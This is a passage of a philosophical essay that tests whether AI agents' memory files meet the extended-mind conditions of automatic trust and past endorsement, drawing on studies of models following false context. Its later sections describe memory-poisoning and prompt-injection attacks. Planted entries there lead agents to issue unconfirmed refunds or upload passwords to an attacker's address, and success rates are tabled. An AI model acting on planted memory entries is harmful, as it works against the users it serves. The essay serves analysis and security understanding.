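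A further test of the same five models casts doubt on whether these rates show automatic endorsement. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, they followed the false sentence almost every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, with the sentence still in the prompt, they followed it in between 6% and 71% of cases, depending on the model. Much of the apparent trust therefore came from how the models understood the task. A user who puts a sentence before a question usually wants an answer based on it, and a model can give one without accepting the sentence, as a student does in an exercise that begins "suppose that". When models followed the false sentence despite being told to use their own knowledge, they are more likely to have accepted it, though in some cases they may only have been continuing the text.

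The results still matter for the deployment entry because a model's training contains nothing about this team, so the model accepts the entry about as readily as it would a false claim about an obscure film. If a model follows an unsourced sentence this readily, a memory file can score high even if the agent trusts it no more than other text.

### Notes compared with other text

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) comes closest to the comparison in the invented table. The researchers tested four small models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on everyday tasks such as booking a meeting room. In 150 of their scenarios, the prompt included the current room from an authoritative calendar. They then added an outdated room, presented as a memory, a document or an earlier message, and kept the wording otherwise the same.

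| Model size (billions of weights) | Followed it as a memory | As a document | As an earlier message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30.7% | 61.8% | 21.8% |
| 1.7 | 5.6% | 11.3% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The three smaller models followed the document more often than the memory, and for the largest the difference was not statistically significant. Clark's comparison requires people to trust a notebook more than an outside source, but calling the text a memory gave it no consistent advantage over a document. The models followed a memory somewhat more often than an earlier message. The larger models followed the outdated item so rarely that a difference would have been hard to detect, and all of these models are far smaller than the ones that run commercial coding agents.

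Labelling the outdated item as notes even made the models less likely to follow it. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the label, the rate at which the models followed the item rose by 23 to 39 percentage points on average. In the same tests, giving the item an official-sounding source raised the rate by only 11 to 14 points. A plausible explanation is that the label helped the models tell a stored note from current information, which would make their caution sensible.

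The models also did not check anything in these experiments, because all the evidence was already in the prompt as fixed text. The results therefore measure only which of two claims a model prefers. A full test of automatic endorsement would also have to record whether the agent looks for evidence.

In another 150 scenarios, the prompt contained no current information, and the models followed the outdated memory in 92 to 100% of cases. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but Otto would also walk to the wrong street if his notebook listed it. Following a note when there is no other information counts as evidence that the agent meets the automatic-trust condition, even if the outcome is bad.

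### Old entries and new evidence

Dates had a much larger effect than official-sounding sources on the bigger models. When the current calendar was in view, the 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain outdated note. When Hu and Ramachandran made the note look as current as they could, that model followed it every time, while the smallest model did so in 63% of cases. Dating the outdated note one day later than the current information was enough to cause the change. The larger models read the dates more accurately, which seems to have made them easier to mislead.

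Correct records of dates and origins helped a lot. In a separate comparison, adding them to the two items raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41% to 95% and the smallest model's from 49% to 79%. All four models did best when the researchers removed the outdated item, so the model didn't have to choose between the two.

Real entries often become outdated without anyone contradicting them. Suppose the agent's notes contain the deployment rule, and a later note records that the team has deleted every branch except main. The later note doesn't mention deployment, but an attentive reader would stop relying on the rule. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios with indirect conflicts like this one, and the best model reached an overall accuracy of 55.2%. Models often retrieved the newer evidence but failed to act on it, and they tended to accept outdated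 assumptions in the user's question.

The surrounding software seldom makes up for this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers trace the evidence behind agents' actions, found that every memory system it reviewed could write and retrieve entries, but none fully supported handling conflicts or verifying entries against evidence. Separate monitoring systems did better. In most agents, then, the memory system passes retrieved entries to the model without checking them, and the model must decide whether to accept them. Otto's notebook has no such check either, so an agent can meet the condition without one, though its mistakes are then more likely to persist.

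### Whether agents recognise their own words

Otto may trust his notebook partly because it is in his own handwriting. Models sometimes treat their own work more leniently, but the effect depends on where the text appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes. Models gave the same action a better rating when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation.

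The bias also made the ratings less accurate. When a user presented the code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen correct change had a 0.99 probability of receiving a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. When the model rated code it had written in its previous turn, the probability fell to 0.92. The effect was strongest for work the model had just produced and weak or absent for work by people or other models. Telling the model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias.

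This suggests that the heading "Notes you saved earlier" would do little to make an agent trust a memory file. The notes that Claude Code loads on Thursday don't appear as the agent's own earlier turns in that session, so they lack the feature that produced the leniency. The agent would be most lenient towards what it wrote a few minutes ago, when it least needs a memory file. But rating code is a different task from accepting a fact about a team, so an experiment with saved notes might give a different result.

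Models also often fail to notice when words attributed to them are not theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text into the model's side of the conversation that argued for the other option, and asked whether any of its earlier words had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm. If $d$ is the share of insertions it noticed and $f$ the share of false alarms, its balanced accuracy is

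$$\frac{d + (1-f)}{2}$$

With $d = 0.35$ and $f = 0$, this is about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most effective prompting raised the model's detection rate to 95% for text inserted into its reasoning, so the model can notice more than it ordinarily does.

In longer records of agents at work, the models relied partly on superficial clues. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every coding session, including most of its own successful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags, which the test software had added by accident, as a sign that another model had written the text.

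None of this counts against automatic endorsement. Clark asks how people treat the information they retrieve, and Inga doesn't identify the author of a memory before she relies on it. An agent that accepts a note without noticing who wrote it is accepting it even more automatically, but its trust is then only weak evidence that it wrote the note itself.

### Inga also monitors her memory

Requiring automatic trust may hold Otto to a stricter standard than Inga. Michaelian (2012) argues in *Is external memory memory?* that human memory fails most of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, including this one. When a person retrieves a memory, other mental processes help determine whether they accept it. One of these, source monitoring, estimates where the memory came from, using signs such as how detailed it is and how well it fits with other information. Another treats ease of recall as a sign of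 accuracy. People reject many of the memories they retrieve, so if Inga's memory is the standard, Otto shouldn't have to accept every line of his notebook.

Michaelian proposes a weaker condition, under which the person decides whether to accept or reject what they retrieve and trusts at least some of it. Otto meets this condition too, since he chooses to accept everything. But it would no longer exclude web search engines like Google, because people also decide which search results to accept and trust some of them.

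He also considers the defence that Clark and Chalmers were describing belief and didn't need to describe memory accurately. He replies that it is hard to see what their conditions could be for, if not memory. But his own account suggests that they could be for identifying beliefs, since he holds that a stored record counts as a standing belief only if the person tends to accept it on retrieval. If Inga regularly rejects a memory, she still has the memory, but it isn't one of her beliefs. On this view, automatic endorsement separates the records that are beliefs from those that aren't, and we should apply it to each entry rather than to the whole file. An agent might accept the deployment rule without question and habitually doubt a note about last year's deadlines.

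Clark's later wording also answers much of Michaelian's objection, because it requires only "more-or-less" automatic endorsement and compares the notebook with something "retrieved clearly" from biological memory. Inga's monitoring relies on signs such as detail and ease of recall, so a clear memory has generally passed it already. The notebook therefore needs the same trust that Inga gives a memory after this quick and largely unnoticed assessment. The objection has more force against the 1998 wording, which has no such qualification.

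This leaves room for an agent that is sensitive to dates and labels. A model that gives less weight to a note because it is older than the calendar is doing something like source monitoring, even if the small Qwen models did it so crudely that a one-day difference could mislead them. An agent that opens the deployment log is doing something different, because it is looking for evidence independent of the entry. If it checks the log only occasionally, when an entry looks old or odd, it still treats the entry much as Inga treats her memory. But if it checks before every deployment and never checks facts it learned in training, it treats the entry as people treat a search result.

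## Past endorsement: who wrote the entry and who accepted it

Past endorsement concerns how an entry got into the file, whereas availability and trust concern how the agent uses it now. An agent can therefore have the deployment entry in view, accept it without checking, and still differ from Otto. Otto wrote the museum's address in his notebook because he had come to believe it. The agent may be reading a rule that a developer typed a year ago or that a separate program extracted from a conversation.

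### Accepting an entry and causing it to be there

The fourth feature on Clark and Chalmers's list combines two requirements. The first, prior acceptance, is that the believer "consciously endorsed" the information in the past. The second, the causal link, is that the information is in the store "as a consequence" of that endorsement.

Prior acceptance can hold without the causal link. Suppose Otto read the museum's address in a newspaper, believed it and forgot to write it down, and a friend who knew nothing of this later wrote it in Otto's notebook. Otto had accepted the address, but his acceptance didn't cause the entry. The causal link can't hold without prior acceptance, because it has to start from an acceptance.

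Chalmers explained what he and Clark meant by "endorse" in *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, an online discussion that the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa started. To endorse something is, more or less, to believe it while having it in mind. Otto clearly has beliefs of this kind. But applying the definition to an agent assumes that an instance can believe what is in its context window, which a sceptic about agents' beliefs would deny. The word "consciously" is also a problem, because nobody has settled whether language models are conscious. To apply the condition to agents, we need to replace conscious endorsement with something researchers can observe.

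A better substitute is that the agent assessed the information before saving it, meaning that it would have left the entry out or qualified it if the information had conflicted with other evidence it had. Requiring only that the information was in the context window when the agent wrote the entry would be very weak, because text in the window can influence what a model writes without the model accepting it. Researchers could test for assessment by rerunning Monday's session with a deployment log in the context window that shows every recent deployment coming from main. If the agent still saves the rule without comment, it copied the rule without assessing it. The standard shouldn't be higher than the one Otto meets. He wouldn't write down the museum's address if he knew the museum had moved, but he doesn't call the museum to check first.

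Some philosophers would say that this substitute leaves out the important part, consciousness. Piredda and Di Francesco (2020), in *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion*, reject the fourth condition as it stands but support its appeal to consciousness, because they hold that a state is mental only if it stands in the right relation to a conscious mind. An agent could assess everything it writes without having any conscious states. Because nobody can currently apply a consciousness requirement to an agent, the verdicts below rely on assessment.

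### Beliefs that nobody ever accepted

Clark and Chalmers doubted the condition as soon as they had stated it: "perhaps one can acquire beliefs through subliminal perception, or through memory tampering?" Suppose a sign with the museum's address flashes past too briefly for Inga to notice, and she later walks to 53rd Street as confidently as if she had looked it up. We might well say she believes the museum is there, although she never consciously accepted it. If so, it seems unfair to require conscious acceptance of Otto just because his memory is on paper. Piredda and Di Francesco likewise call it arbitrary, at the least, to impose the condition only on beliefs outside the head.

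Aizawa offered a more ordinary example. People believe that kangaroos can't fly, even if the thought has never occurred to them. Chalmers replied that this case is different, since it counts as a belief partly because it follows from the person's other beliefs. His reply would also cover some entries in memory files. If a user has told the agent that customers receive only tested code and that the tested code is on the release branch, a program might write down the deployment rule even though nobody stated it. The rule would follow from two things the agent had accepted.

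Aizawa also mentioned grammar. If some knowledge of language is innate, speakers may believe rules of grammar that they never considered or learned. A model's knowledge from training raises the same difficulty on a far larger scale. During training, the model never considers a claim about software branches and decides to keep it. So if a model believes anything because of its weights, it believes a great deal that it never endorsed in the required sense. That makes the past-endorsement condition harder to defend for agents than for people. Inga thought about the museum's address when she learned it, but an agent's built-in knowledge has no such history, and it would be odd to require one only of the agent's files.

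### Six possible authors

Whether an entry meets the condition depends on who wrote it and on what we put in Otto's place. The current instance is the simplest to assess, because it fails the condition whoever wrote the entry, unless the entry dates from its own session. Thursday's instance did not exist on Monday, so it can't have accepted anything then. It may read the deployment rule at nine o'clock, accept it, and deploy at ten. By then it has accepted the rule in the past, but that acceptance isn't why the rule is in the file.

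The other two candidates give more varied results.

| Who wrote the entry | If Otto's counterpart is the weights | If it is the model, scaffold and files together |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in an earlier session | Both parts hold | Both parts hold |
| An automatic summariser | Depends on which model summarised | Prior acceptance may hold; the causal link is doubtful |
| The user | Both hold if the agent assessed and saved it; otherwise neither | The same |
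| A developer | Neither holds | Neither holds, unless the agent later reviews the entry and keeps it |
| Another agent | Both hold if it runs on the same weights | Neither holds |
| The agent, under an earlier model | Neither holds | Both hold if the agent survives the change of model |

An entry that the agent wrote in one of its own earlier sessions comes closest to Otto's. For example, a developer corrects the agent on Monday, and the agent finds nothing that conflicts with the correction and saves it as a rule. The larger system has then accepted the rule, and the rule is in the file as a result. The weights also meet the condition, but too easily, since they may have endorsed the opposite rule for another customer that day.

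When a summariser writes the entry, whether the agent has accepted it depends largely on how the software works. In the compaction system that Waites built, a second agent pauses the first, then replaces its memory with a summary. The first agent can't approve the summary because it isn't running when the second agent installs it. It may have accepted the deployment rule earlier in the conversation, in which case prior acceptance holds. But a summariser selects what looks important, which is different from judging what is true. It can turn a user's remark that the team might move its deployments to release next month into a statement that the team deploys from release, which nobody has accepted.

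Waites's system also lets the agent or the user pin a document, and the software then puts it back word for word after each compaction. If the agent pins the deployment rule because it has accepted it, pinning restores the causal link between that acceptance and the rule's survival. If the user pins the rule, it survives because of the user's judgement.

Users can add an entry by typing it into the file themselves, which involves the agent no more than the friend's note involved Otto. They can also tell the agent to remember something. The agent then writes the entry, but it may do so without accepting the content, as a secretary can take down a letter without agreeing with it. The agent has both written and accepted the entry only if it would have objected to a statement it had reason to think false.

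Developers write instruction files and system messages before the session starts, and often before anyone has used the agent. These texts resemble the printed pages at the front of a diary, such as a map of the underground. Otto might consult the map every day and trust it completely, but he did not write it, and nothing on it is there because he accepted it.

Otto could make a friend's note his own to some extent. If he checked it, found it correct and left it in place when he could have crossed it out, it would still be there partly because he accepted it. An agent could adopt an entry in the same way, by checking it against the deployment log and keeping it. This is plausible for Claude Code's notes directory, where Claude can edit and delete entries. It is less plausible for an organisation's instruction file, which stays in place whether or not the agent accepts it.

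An agent may share its memory store with another agent, such as a testing agent that might record which branch the team deploys from. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists direct observation, other agents and outside sources as possible origins of an agent's memories, and argues that an agent should weigh them differently. The testing agent's entry fails the condition as Clark and Chalmers wrote it, because a different agent accepted it. Treating the model's weights as the endorser again gives a strange result, because if both agents run on the same model, the entry counts as endorsed.

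An entry may also change meaning when it moves from one agent to another. *Further thoughts on memory* discusses Schechtman's view that a memory's content depends partly on the rest of the person's psychology, so that some of it is lost in a transplant to a different mind. The paper replies that content depends on the person's relation to their physical and social surroundings. Either kind of dependence could matter for the deployment rule. A note about "the release branch" may mislead an agent that lacks the surrounding notes, or one whose own team uses that name for something else.

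The last author in the table is the same agent before the provider replaced its model. The notes stay on the disk, and the new model reads what the old one accepted. If the weights are the believer, the believer has changed and the condition fails. If the believer is instead the larger system, it may have survived the change, but that is not obvious. Foster asks whether an agent is still the same one after its memory moves to new hardware or software, and which of two copies would be the original. He includes agents' identity among the problems that researchers do not yet understand well enough to tackle directly.

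### Whether the file makes the agent the same

The verdicts for the larger system depend on the assumption that Monday's and Thursday's sessions belong to one agent. The weights and the scaffold's code can't establish that, because many other agents run on them too. The file is most of what the two sessions share with each other but not with a stranger's session. Foster even defines an agent's memory as stored state that we interpret as part of the agent's continuing identity.

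This could make the condition circular. The deployment entry counts as endorsed by the agent because the same agent wrote it on Monday. But on this account, it was the same agent because Thursday's session inherited the entry. No inherited entry could then fail the condition. Suppose a developer copies notes from another project's agent into this agent's directory. If inheriting notes is enough to make two sessions parts of one agent, the copying makes the other project's sessions part of this agent's past, and this agent has endorsed everything they wrote.

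Philosophers met a similar problem in the theory of personal identity. John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times, and on the theory that grew out of this, memory makes someone the same person over the years. Joseph Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), objected that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity", just as knowing something can't make it true. Inga can know from her memory of visiting the museum that she was the visitor, but only because she really was the person who visited.

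Butler also pointed out that if memory made someone the same person over time, nobody would have done anything they can't remember. Similarly, the agent may have read the deployment log on Monday and saved nothing about it. If the file makes it the same agent on Thursday, we have to say that Thursday's agent saved the rule but never read the log, although the agent did both in Monday's session.

Many defenders of memory theories have replied with an idea from Shoemaker's *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970). Remembering an event requires that the person who remembers it was aware of it at the time. Shoemaker defined a wider notion, quasi-remembering, which requires only that someone was aware of it. The present state must still correspond to the earlier awareness and, he assumed, result from it in an appropriate way. Because this definition doesn't mention personal identity, a theory can use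 it to explain personal identity without circularity. *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* describes how such links can also overlap. Someone today can be the same person as a child they don't remember being if they remember being a student who remembered being that child.

The fourth condition can be handled the same way. We can call an entry quasi-endorsed if some session accepted the information and the entry is in the file because of that. This definition can be applied without knowing which sessions belong to the same agent. We could then treat sessions as one agent when enough links of this kind connect them. For example, Thursday's session might belong to the same agent as Monday's because it relies on entries from Wednesday's session, which relied on entries from Monday's.

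The parallel with Shoemaker is incomplete. He excluded knowledge inferred from present evidence such as diaries and photographs, and a memory file looks very much like a diary. Clark and Chalmers would answer that Otto doesn't infer the address from his notebook. They think his reading is closer to introspection than to perceiving something outside him. That answer suits an agent that simply acts on its notes, but not one that infers from a note's date and heading whether the note is likely to be true. Not everyone accepts that quasi-memory solves the original problem, either. According to *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009), most philosophers who sympathise with Locke have tried to meet Butler's objection, but John McDowell argued that their newer theories are open to a similar objection.

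Quasi-endorsement is also too weak to replace the fourth condition. The people who compile a telephone directory accept each number before they print it, and the number is there because they accepted it. Every entry is therefore quasi-endorsed, and so is almost anything that somebody wrote down sincerely. The notes copied from another project are quasi-endorsed too. To exclude these notes, we would have to say how something a person has accepted must get into the file, which again raises the question of whose file it is.

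A less ambitious answer is to identify the agent without using the entries. Butler observed that when a man swears that the same tree has stood in a place for fifty years, he means the same for the purposes of property and common life, even if no particle of the original tree is left. He thought persons needed a stricter kind of sameness, but a software team can manage with the looser kind. It can treat "our deployment agent" as whatever runs under a certain account, on a certain project, with a certain directory for its notes. Past endorsement then means that an earlier session under that account assessed the information and saved it. The copied notes don't meet this condition, because no session of this agent accepted them, and the definition is no longer circular. However, the agent's identity then depends partly on how the team keeps its records.

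On this reading the agent doesn't have to recognise the entry as its own. Klein and Nichols, in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient who accurately remembers scenes from his past but doesn't feel that the memories are his. They conclude that one component supplies a memory's content and another supplies the feeling of ownership. The patient was still present at those scenes. Likewise, an agent may have endorsed a note on Monday even if it can't tell who wrote it, as models often can't.

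### Keeping the condition or dropping it

By 2008 Clark found both keeping and dropping the condition unattractive. Piredda and Di Francesco quote him as writing that it "looks too strong", but that dropping it "opens the floodgates" to an unwelcome number of beliefs.

If past endorsement is a strict requirement, most of what developers, background programs and other agents write for an agent can't count as the agent's beliefs. That includes the instruction file, which meets the availability condition better than any other kind of memory. The notes the agent writes for itself best meet the past endorsement condition, but the agent may never open them. Apart from the index lines that load at the start of a session, little of what Claude Code stores meets both conditions well.

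If we drop the past-endorsement condition, the number of beliefs grows very fast. Piredda and Di Francesco take up the philosopher Robert Rupert's example of a telephone number service so quick and reliable that a person always uses it and never doubts it. Without past endorsement, that person seems to believe every number in the service before asking for any of them. An agent with a search tool for a company's archive would similarly believe a million documents that no session has read, including both documents in every pair that contradict each other. Attributing these beliefs to the larger system rather than the instance, much as a committee can know more than any of its members, makes their number easier to accept but does not remove the contradictions.

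The requirement of automatic trust limits which outside resources count as part of a person's mind, and Piredda and Di Francesco, like Clark, rely on it to exclude Google. It may exclude much less for agents, because leading models readily followed false sentences that had no source. Past endorsement would then have to exclude the rest. This is probably the best reason to keep past endorsement as a condition, and it applies more to agents than to Otto.

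The case for dropping the past-endorsement condition starts from the role of belief in explaining action. Clark and Chalmers focus on external features that guide action in the present, and they contrast their view with an older one on which what someone believes depends on events in the distant past. Two files with the same text lead to the same deployment on Thursday, whoever wrote them, so authorship adds nothing to the explanation. When history does affect what happens next, it usually does so through something in the present file. For example, if Monday's instance recorded why it accepted the rule, a later instance can see when that reason no longer applies.

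Clark and Chalmers also allow that a person's beliefs might be stored with a spouse, a secretary or an accountant, and they say that what matters is a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. They don't mention past endorsement there, and an accountant's records contain many figures that the client has never seen. Rupert objects to the past-endorsement condition on principle. If an outside entry counts as a belief only after someone has consciously endorsed it, and conscious endorsement happens inside the head, then the traditional inner subject keeps the special status that the extended mind thesis was supposed to remove.

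Clark and Chalmers leave room for a compromise in the footnote where they allow that reliable consultation could be a disposition. They don't rule out that history matters, "as long as the main burden is carried by features of the present." Past endorsement could then strengthen the case for a belief without being necessary. Chalmers took a similar line in the discussion with Aizawa, saying that none of the four features is necessary. On this view, a developer's deployment rule that the agent always consults and trusts is a somewhat weaker case of belief than the same rule in the agent's own notes.

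The compromise works better for the deployment rule than for the telephone service. It implies that the caller believes a million numbers, though less clearly than Otto believes the museum's address, and many people would say the caller doesn't believe them at all.

Piredda and Di Francesco therefore replace past endorsement with transparent access. A resource is transparent when its user attends to the task and not to the resource, as when a skilled carpenter uses a hammer without noticing it. They accept that even an electronic phone book could hold someone's beliefs if it met the other three conditions and had become transparent to its owner. But part of their test is how using the resource feels, which nobody knows how to establish for an agent. Entries that the scaffold loads automatically do better on the rest of the test, such as immediate access and close integration with other processes,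 whoever wrote them. For agents, then, their proposal is much like dropping the past-endorsement condition. The deployment rule would have the same standing whether the agent saved it on Monday after reading the log or a stranger added it on Tuesday night.

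## How third parties change agent memory

Several kinds of people can change what the agent reads on Thursday. A stranger can add a deployment rule on Tuesday night, the author of a web page can mislead the agent into saving a false rule, and an administrator can correct an outdated rule. Each of these changes has a counterpart in a story about Otto.

| Route | Otto's notebook | The deployment rule |
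|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | A stranger writes a false address in it | Someone changes "release" to "main" in the file |
| Deception | Someone lies to Otto, and he writes the lie down himself | The agent reads a false policy document and saves a note about it |
| False record | Someone slips in an account of a museum visit that never happened, and Otto finds it when he plans his next visit | A search before deployment returns an invented record of a successful deployment from main |
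| Deletion | Someone tears out the page with the address | The rule disappears from the file |
| Correction | Otto's sister updates the address after the museum moves | A developer updates the rule after the team changes its practice |

Security researchers use the term "memory poisoning" to mean putting false or harmful entries into an agent's memory so that later sessions act on them. It often begins with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in content it will read, such as an email. OWASP, which publishes lists of common software security risks, includes memory poisoning in its top ten for agents. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of that entry attributes the problem to agents keeping untrusted input after they have processed it.

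### Direct edits

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested direct edits to the memory of OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's email, payment account and files. OpenClaw keeps facts it has learned in MEMORY.md, a file the scaffold loads at the start of every session. The researchers put false content in the file, started a session and sent a request that fitted the content. In one test, the false entry described a habit of issuing refunds, and the request was for "the usual refund pass". The agent refunded a batch of payments without asking for confirmation, which it did ask for when the entry was absent.

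The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took a harmful action without asking for confirmation. The researchers ran each of the 12 scenarios five times.

| Model | Unaltered memory | False content in MEMORY.md |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 80.0% |

Changes to the files that describe the owner and the agent's own role succeeded somewhat less often, 61 to 93% of the time. In one case, the researchers listed an outsider's web address as the owner's backup location, and the agent uploaded passwords and keys to it.

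These rates apply only when the false content is already in the file and the owner makes a request that fits it. The researchers arranged both, so the figures don't measure how often an outsider could succeed in editing the file. Someone who can change files on the owner's computer could also do a lot of damage without involving the agent. But some memory files are easier to reach. For example, anyone whose changes a team accepts into its project can alter the shared instruction file.

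### Deceiving the agent into writing the entry

An attacker who can't access the memory file can try to get the agent to write to it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this on six leading models. The attacker controlled a document that the user gave to the assistant, but had no access to the assistant's memory or to any later conversation. The researchers paired documents such as news articles and legal filings with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 concerned how the assistant talks to the user, such as a preference for a certain brand, and 200 concerned its actions, such as where to upload files. The researchers used language models to search for a form of attack that worked across many documents.

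| Model | Stored a false memory about conversation | Stored one about actions | Acted on one about actions, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The last column covers later requests on a related topic. A separate model selected relevant memories for these requests, and it retrieved the false one at least 94% of the time. For unrelated requests, it retrieved the false memory 13 to 18% of the time.

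The attack works only if the agent stores the entry, retrieves it and acts on it, so the overall success rate is roughly the product of the rates for those three stages. For memories about actions and related requests, that gives about 69% for GPT-5.5 (0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79) and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also combined the stages and found overall rates between 3% and 66% across the six models. Sonnet was well protected mainly because it seldom stored such entries. When it retrieved one, it still acted on it more than half the time.

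The storage rates also depend on the quality of the attack and on the scaffold. A cruder attack, based on a fake user review, led GPT-5.5 to store the false memory in under 5% of cases, though it still worked on DeepSeek V4-Pro in 79% of cases about conversation. All six models stored fewer false memories when a separate program decided what to store, and GPT-5.5 also stored fewer with a scaffold in the style of Claude's or Gemini's. The researchers then tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites, and 24 worked on ChatGPT and 24 on Claude. They chose these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that real products are vulnerable, but not how often an attack would work.

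Someone could get a falsehood into Otto's notebook by dictating it to him or by making him believe it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) separate these cases for agents in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Some of their attacks were direct instructions to remember something. Others presented a plausible falsehood and relied on the agent's standing instructions to save useful information, which is closer to lying to Otto. They ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and on HERMES, another agent, with the same model in both. OpenClaw stored 18% of the dictated entries and 8% of the plausible falsehoods. HERMES, whose instructions encourage it to save more, stored 43% of the dictated entries and 65% of the plausible falsehoods.

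Stored entries also affected later sessions less often on OpenClaw (17% of the time on average) than on HERMES (65%). Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in later effect to HERMES putting its memory into the context window at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw, they say, retrieves memories only when the agent runs a search. Loading memory at every start, which best meets the availability condition, therefore also gives a planted entry the most influence. In the direct-edit experiment, OpenClaw did load MEMORY.md at every start, which may partly explain why false content was so much more effective there, although the models also differed.

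Developers train models to give tool output less authority than a user's messages, but this ranking doesn't seem to apply to stored entries. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memory shifted the answers of ten agents towards the attacker's target in 55 to 67% of cases. The rate was higher when the false content came from a tool or another agent than when it came from the user. Dash and colleagues observe that current systems can't reliably track where a stored entry came from, so a model that reads it later may not be able to apply the ranking.

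Companies already try to plant entries for commercial reasons. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When someone clicks the button, the link passes the instruction to their AI assistant along with the request for a summary. The instruction is to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were attempts, and nobody knows how many assistants stored the recommendation. Security researchers have also planted entries in demonstrations. Dash and colleagues cite two from 2025, one by Johann Rehberger on Google's Gemini and one by Palo Alto Networks on Amazon Bedrock.

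### One entry in many sessions

If the agent saves nothing, an injected instruction can do harm only in the session where the agent reads it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where the user wants invoices sent. If the agent saves that false preference, it might misdirect every later invoice instead of just one.

To measure this, they added false text to one tool result in the first session of a series. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks, such as banking or booking travel, and the attacker did nothing more. They ran 93 series of between 3 and 35 sessions with each of five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. Let $r$ be the share of later sessions in which the system retrieved the planted text, and $u$ the share of those in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The share of all later sessions affected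 through memory is then

$$b = r \times u$$

| Memory system | $r$ | $u$ | $b$ | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| A-MEM | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
| Memora | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |

With A-MEM, a single planted text would therefore affect four or five of the next ten tasks on average. The table gives the results after a language model had refined the text for each memory system. Before refinement, $b$ was between 8% and 21%.

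The refined text also did more harm later than at first. In the session where the agent read it, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 4 to 26% of cases, which was below $b$ for every memory system. Someone who monitored only that session could easily conclude that the attack had failed.

When an agent acts on a planted entry, it may also save a record of what it did that repeats the falsehood. In 20 to 53% of the sessions that retrieved planted text, depending on the system, the agent received both an original entry and a later one derived from it. Otto would be in a similar position if he copied the false address onto a new page and later took the two pages as confirming each other.

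In longer series of sessions that mixed different kinds of work, the effect faded with time for four of the five systems. With Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in the context window, the agent still did what the attacker wanted in about 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions after the planting.

An entry can also spread beyond the project where it started. Cisco found a way to compromise Claude Code's memory so that the agent gave insecure advice in every project and session, even after the computer restarted. In response, Anthropic removed the capability involved from Claude Code's system prompt. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes how one poisoned item could reach other users and the agents that work under the compromised agent. Only Otto reads his notebook, so a false address in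 it would mislead only him.

### False records in a searchable store

In a searchable store, a planted record has no effect until a search retrieves it, typically when a similar task comes up. Early studies suggested that such attacks nearly always worked. AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues, 2024) required direct access to the store, but MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025) needed only to send the agent queries, as an ordinary user can. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites Dong and colleagues as reporting that over 95% of their injections succeeded, and that the attack changed later answers in over 70% of cases on most datasets. The attack matters most when several people share a store, because one user's queries can then affect another user's answers.

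Sunil and colleagues tested a similar attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The false records contained instructions to treat one patient's identifier as referring to another patient. When the agent's memory was empty before the attack, GPT-4o-mini gave the wrong patient's data in 62% of trials. When the memory already contained six ordinary records, two of them about the patient in question, the rate fell to about 6%. For a small Llama model, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

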